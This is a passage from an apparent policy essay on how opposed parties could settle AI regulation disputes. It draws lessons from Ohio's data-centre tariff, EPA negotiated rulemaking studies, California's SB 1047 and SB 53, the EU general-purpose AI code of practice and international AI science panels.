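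AEP Ohio's engineers tested the network at several levels of demand, which is a first step in robust planning. The parties could then have looked for a plan that would work acceptably whether the region needed one line or three, for example by committing to the first line and setting the level of signed demand that would justify the next. The tariff makes this easier because it lets AEP Ohio group customers by the upgrade they need.

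### Where nobody can send a bill

Ohio's approach depended on conditions that most AI disputes lack. Electricity use is easy to measure, the developers wanted something the utility could refuse to provide, and they had enough money to pay for a mistake. A legislator who predicts that AI will advance slowly wants nothing from a regulator, and even an AI company's deposit could cover only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe.

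Developers also know their own plans better than anyone else does, so a financial stake makes them reveal useful information. Nobody has comparable knowledge of when AI will automate research, so a bet on the date shows how confident the two bettors are but gives a legislature little new information. Data-centre contracts are similarly limited as evidence about AI, because companies that commit to 12 years of payments probably expect people to use a lot of AI, which is compatible with both the fast-progress and the gradual-progress view.

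The approach fits better where an AI company has private knowledge and wants permission. Under the licensing law discussed earlier, a company could declare before training what it expects a model to be able to do. If it declared modest abilities, it would face light checks, but also a long delay if the finished model exceeded them. If it declared dangerous abilities, it would pay for strict safeguards from the start. A company would lose by understating its forecast, much as a developer in Ohio loses by reserving capacity it won't use. The law would need tests that companies couldn't easily manipulate and a delay costly enough to matter. If the penalty were as small as Ohio's study fee, companies would probably accept it and understate their forecasts anyway.

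## Who takes part, and whether the result binds anyone

In Ohio, the developers and the utility never agreed on how much power data centres would need. They still got a decision because a commission had the authority to choose between their settlements and no developer could connect without the utility. Parties to an AI dispute can analyse it carefully together and still reach no decision if nobody has the authority to make one, or if one of them does better by walking away.

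The best evidence on these questions comes from negotiated rulemaking, which American federal agencies have used since the 1980s. An agency normally drafts a regulation, publishes it for comment and then issues a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. In a negotiated rulemaking, the agency first forms a committee, usually of no more than 25 members, from its own staff and the affected companies, campaign groups and other organisations. If the committee agrees on a text, the agency normally publishes it for comment as its proposal.

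### What a party loses by walking away

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that a coal-fired power plant in Arizona cut its sulphur emissions by 70% to clear the haze over the Grand Canyon. The owners expected this to cost about $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted a 90% cut, which the plant would have to meet every three hours. Neither side liked the proposal, so both had a reason to look for something better. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) recounts that after two months of talks the two sides settled on a 90% cut averaged over a year, and the EPA adopted it.

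The invented example shows why an unwelcome alternative helps parties settle. When the legislature notices a fast future only half the time, both parties reject the compromise of preparing and waiting, which leaves A with an expected loss of 22.25 and B with 5.375. But if the legislature is equally likely to pass the rule or drop it after failed talks, A's expected loss without a deal is 23 and B's is 8, so both do better by accepting the compromise. If B knows that failed talks will lead to no rule, it has no reason to settle.

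An agency can create this pressure by publishing its own draft and a date for issuing it, but it can't make everyone take part. The mediator Lawrence Susskind wrote in Boston Review that a process cannot go forward if a key player refuses to join. He added that groups that don't join can still comment at the end, so they may lose little by staying out.

The Grand Canyon settlement also ended up in court. Five irrigation districts that bought electricity from the plant had not taken part in the talks, and they sued because they expected to pay more for power. The court ruled against them a year and a half after the EPA issued the rule.

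### Were negotiated rules faster and safer from lawsuits?

Coglianese tested whether negotiated rulemaking led to quicker rules and fewer lawsuits, as its supporters had promised. He found only 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed by the end of 1996, about 0.07% of all their final rules since 1983. He compared the 12 from the EPA with the agency's ordinary rules.

The 12 negotiated rules took an average of 1,013 days from the announcement of the committee to the final text, about three months less than the 1,108 days an earlier study had found for 150 of the EPA's more substantial rules. Even that saving is doubtful, because Coglianese's count left out the preparation before the announcement and three unfinished negotiations. If the EPA had completed all three at the end of 1996, the average would have risen to 1,129 days. The earlier study had found that negotiation saved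 eleven months, but it covered only four negotiated rules, which turned out to be unusually quick. A government report relied on that study and also cited an EPA official's estimate that the agency had saved 6 to 18 months on seven negotiated rules.

Coglianese searched court records and found that opponents had challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules, compared with about 26% of all EPA rules from 1987 to 1991 and 35% of the significant ones under two major environmental laws from 1980 to 1991. Many officials and scholars had believed that opponents challenged 80% of the EPA's rules in court, and a government report had claimed that negotiation cut this to 20%.

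Twelve rules is a small sample. If each negotiated rule had faced the ordinary 35% chance of a lawsuit, at least six would have ended up in court about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence for Coglianese's suggestion that formal negotiation can create new conflicts. It is stronger evidence against the promised 20% rate, at which six or more challenges would happen only about one time in fifty.

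Philip Harter, a lawyer who had done much to develop the method, objected that Coglianese had measured the time wrongly, had ignored differences between lawsuits, and had missed the point because negotiation produced better rules. Some of this criticism has merit. Work on a rule about chemical leaks, for instance, was delayed when Congress amended the Clean Air Act. Coglianese replied that new laws delay ordinary rules too. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) rejected all three objections and found no credible evidence that the rules were better.

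Coglianese found that the EPA tended to choose rules of middling importance for negotiation. This weakens the objection that a fair comparison would favour the method because the agency negotiated its hardest rules. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, consider his sample small and some of his methods questionable, but concede that nobody has thoroughly refuted him.

Negotiation gave participants mainly information and a result they could accept. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, summarise interviews with about 150 people who had worked on eight negotiated and six ordinary EPA rules. Those who had negotiated reported learning more and were more satisfied with the rule, although 95% of them named something they disliked. Small groups found the process disproportionately expensive. The researchers had dropped one especially contentious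 negotiation, over pesticides and farm workers, because they had trouble finding its participants, so the results may be somewhat too favourable.

### Whether the agency has to listen

The law does not require an agency to adopt what a committee agrees to. An Education Department official once promised student loan servicers that the department would follow the committee's consensus unless it had compelling reasons not to. Judge Richard Posner ruled in 1996 that the servicers could not enforce the promise, reasoning that enforcement would make the later public comments irrelevant. Binding an agency more firmly to a committee's agreement would reduce the influence of people outside the committee.

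Susskind thinks that agencies seldom have a reason to ignore a consensus if their own staff took part. Agencies seem less keen to start such negotiations than they once were. They announced 63 committees from 1991 to 1999 and 22 from 2000 to 2007. Schuck and Kochevar found 13 more announcements between December 2007 and April 2013, and Congress had required 11 of them.

Schuck and Kochevar conclude that the method works best when a moderate number of easily identified parties have clear, conflicting interests and can make concessions. It worked badly for school standards, where Congress made the Education Department negotiate with representatives of parents, businesses, migrant pupils and many others. Four non-profit groups and a parent sued over who sat on the committee. Rules for AI developers only partly meet these conditions, because the few companies that build the most advanced models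 are easy to identify, but almost everyone could bear the risks and share the benefits.

### Who was missing from the room

The largest comparison of these processes, *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (Beierle and Cayford, 2001), surveys published case studies. It covers 239 cases, selected from more than 1,800 accounts of public involvement in American environmental decisions, and scores each on more than 100 features. About half were negotiations, mediations or other searches for consensus, and the rest were mostly hearings, workshops and advisory committees.

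The consensus processes did better on all five of the survey's goals, which included resolving conflict and improving decisions, but only for the people who took part. They were less likely to consult the wider public, and their members were less representative of it. In 36% of the 73 consensus cases that resolved a conflict, the absence of some groups or issues made agreement possible or easier. Among all the cases with enough information to tell, the share was about three quarters. Beierle and Cayford checked for bias and found that published case studies favour successes, so the true record is probably somewhat worse.

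Opposition often appeared after the parties had agreed. Car makers, oil companies and environmental groups negotiated an EPA rule on cleaner petrol, and the press praised their agreement. The oil industry filed two of its challenges within ten days of the final rule. A trade association of fuel hauliers, which had no representative in the talks, sued because the rule made its members liable for the fuel they carried. Drivers, whom nobody had consulted, then complained about prices and headaches. Near Rochester, New York, 11 selected residents and interest groups agreed on how to control deer. Opponents obtained a court order that delayed the plan, and someone left fake pipe bombs at two supporters' homes.

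In 2008 the US National Research Council reviewed public participation, drawing on social science, practitioners' experience and comparisons of many cases. It concluded that participation usually improves decisions and makes them more legitimate when agencies do it well, but can make matters worse when they do it badly. It noted that ordinary comment procedures are open to everyone but may not influence the outcome. One of its main recommendations was that agencies commit to using the results of participation. *Democracy in Practice*, by Beierle and Cayford, also identifies the agency's responsiveness and the participants' motivation as key factors for success.

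### California's second attempt

California's SB 1047 failed in 2024 partly because of a baseline dispute. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, weakened it in August, and Anthropic then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

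Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people would use them. He also wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which in effect meant getting a better baseline before the state acted.

Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to lead California's report on frontier AI policy: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticised SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft in March 2025, took comments and issued the final report in June. The bill's supporters and opponents did not choose the experts or write the questions, so the process was closer to an ordinary expert panel than to joint fact-finding.

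The group did not settle how fast AI would advance. It wrote that it did not know whether those who feared the most extreme risks were right, but that doing nothing would be very harmful if they were. It noted that evidence of some severe risks had grown while it was working. It recommended that companies disclose more, outsiders evaluate models, the law protect whistleblowers and the state collect incident reports. It took no position on any particular bill.

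Wiener built SB 53 around these ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law contains no duty to take reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audits. The largest fine is $1 million per violation.

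SB 53 mostly avoided the baseline dispute by requiring less of developers. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for targeting the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His view of the right target had apparently not changed much, but the burden was lighter, and most of the leading companies had already published safety policies like those the law requires. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the industry opposed it less strongly than SB 1047.

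A cheap rule can win over a sceptic while doing little for a worried party. Suppose a disclosure law costs 0.3 and reduces the harm in the fast future only from 100 to 90. The law breaks even if the fast future has a 3% probability, so party B, which puts that probability at 5%, narrowly supports it. Party A also supports it, but expects to gain only 2.7, compared with 14 from the full rule.

The working group still deserves some credit. It gave a governor who had vetoed one bill a respectable reason to sign another, and it offered legislators a list of measures that did not depend on a forecast. The law may also narrow the dispute over time, because each year from 2027 the state must publish a summary of the incidents that companies report, and a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions.

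### The European code of practice

The European Union began negotiating the details of its AI Act after passing it. The act required companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to meet new obligations from 2 August 2025, and a code of practice would explain how. The European Commission's AI Office invited companies, academics, campaigners and copyright holders to contribute, and about a thousand took part. Thirteen independent experts chosen by the office wrote three drafts and the final text, which appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

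The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Their makers must examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also decide in advance which level of risk they will not accept and estimate when their models will reach the next risk level. Each company therefore writes down its own baseline and does not have to accept another company's.

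About two dozen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts, especially those on copyright, harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

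These objections were about copyright, legal risk and the scope of the law, so a shared forecast of AI progress would probably not have changed either company's decision. xAI accepted the chapter that depends most on the forecast and rejected the others.

Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could not stop the process, because the AI Act applied to Meta anyway. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it another way and can expect more questions from regulators. If the code had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules itself, and from August 2026 it can fine companies that break the law. By contrast, opponents of California's 2024 AI safety bill needed to persuade only the governor to block it.

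Not all of the thousand participants were negotiators. The experts held separate workshops with the model makers, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave companies privileged access. Civil society groups protested when the third draft moved large-scale discrimination to a list of risks for companies to consider. A broad coalition of authors, musicians and publishers rejected the final text. The code could go ahead without their consent, but the result was an official text issued after a large consultation, not an agreement between opponents.

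### Scientific panels for AI

Two international efforts now try to give governments a common account of the evidence. Governments commissioned the first, the *International AI Safety Report*, after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. Its advisory panel was nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The second is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary that may inform policy but not prescribe it.

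| Process | Who chose the experts or negotiators | Who must act on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint fact-finding | The opposed parties together | Nobody, but the convener should answer for ignoring it |
| Negotiated rulemaking | The agency, after public notice | Nobody; the agency normally proposes an agreed text |
| California working group | The governor | Nobody |
| European code | The AI Office | Companies that sign; the Act binds the rest |
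| International AI Safety Report | Governments and the chair | Nobody |
| UN panel | The Secretary-General proposed, the General Assembly appointed | Nobody |

The opposed parties do not jointly choose the questions and experts in either international body. However, the safety report's 2025 edition had advisers with very different expectations, including Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned that it could wipe out humanity. The report treated slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as possible and recorded that experts disagreed. A legislature can use it to test a law under several forecasts, but it is less useful for learning which forecast is right.

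When the parties don't choose the experts, a company can't delay the work by objecting to each one, and governments can repeat the exercise every year. But the parties can also easily dismiss those experts. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study, for example, would have ignored a change of mind among well-known alignment researchers. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

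Governments could bring the panels closer to joint fact-finding without replacing them. Before the next edition, people who expect fast progress and people who expect gradual progress could each submit questions whose answers would change their minds, and nominate some of the writers for the chapter on future capabilities. Even then, the findings might not end the policy dispute. Ruell and colleagues observe that arguments over science are often part of larger conflicts over values, so disagreement often continues after the parties have settled the science.

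### Delay, representation, speed and rival states

Companies that oppose regulation benefit from longer talks, and they can afford more experts than a campaign group can. The best protection against delay is a deadline with consequences. The European code was late, but the obligations began on the planned date. Governments can also move deadlines, so a deadline puts pressure on companies only while they expect the government to keep it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses.

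Broader membership would make the process fairer but slower. Beierle and Cayford recommend combining a small negotiating group with wider consultation, so that participants in each can check the other's work. Britain's radioactive waste committee did something similar when it heard from citizens' panels and schools before setting its weights. Susskind raises the harder case of future generations, who have no organisation to speak for them, and asks whether proxies should represent them. The two sides on AI would probably want different proxies, one for people who might never be born after a catastrophe and the other for patients whose cures a slowdown might delay.

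For people who expect fast AI progress, the most serious objection to negotiation is that it is slow. A negotiation that began in December 2026 and took as long as the EPA's average would end in September 2029, two years after the date by which Kokotajlo's group expects a superhuman AI researcher. Narrower processes have moved faster. The Coast Guard negotiated rules for Chicago's drawbridges in 179 days, the European code took a little over nine months, and California went from veto to new law in a year. But drawbridges are a small subject, and neither AI process addressed the hardest issue, whether to slow development. A legislature that fears it has little time could pass a temporary rule first and negotiate its replacement while the rule is in force, so that companies would lose by delaying.

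Finally, a state that regulates alone may lose business to its rivals. This argument is weaker for products than for research, because the AI Act covers any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. A model that a company uses only in its own laboratories could escape such a law, and people with the fast-progress view expect the danger to begin with that internal use. A national government may also oppose the laws of its own states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

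No court or commission can impose a settlement on the United States and China, so each would have to prefer an agreement to what it expects without one. A treaty can still make it expensive to stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join. An agreement on AI could raise the cost of staying out by restricting trade in advanced chips, as long as countries outside it could not make enough of their own.
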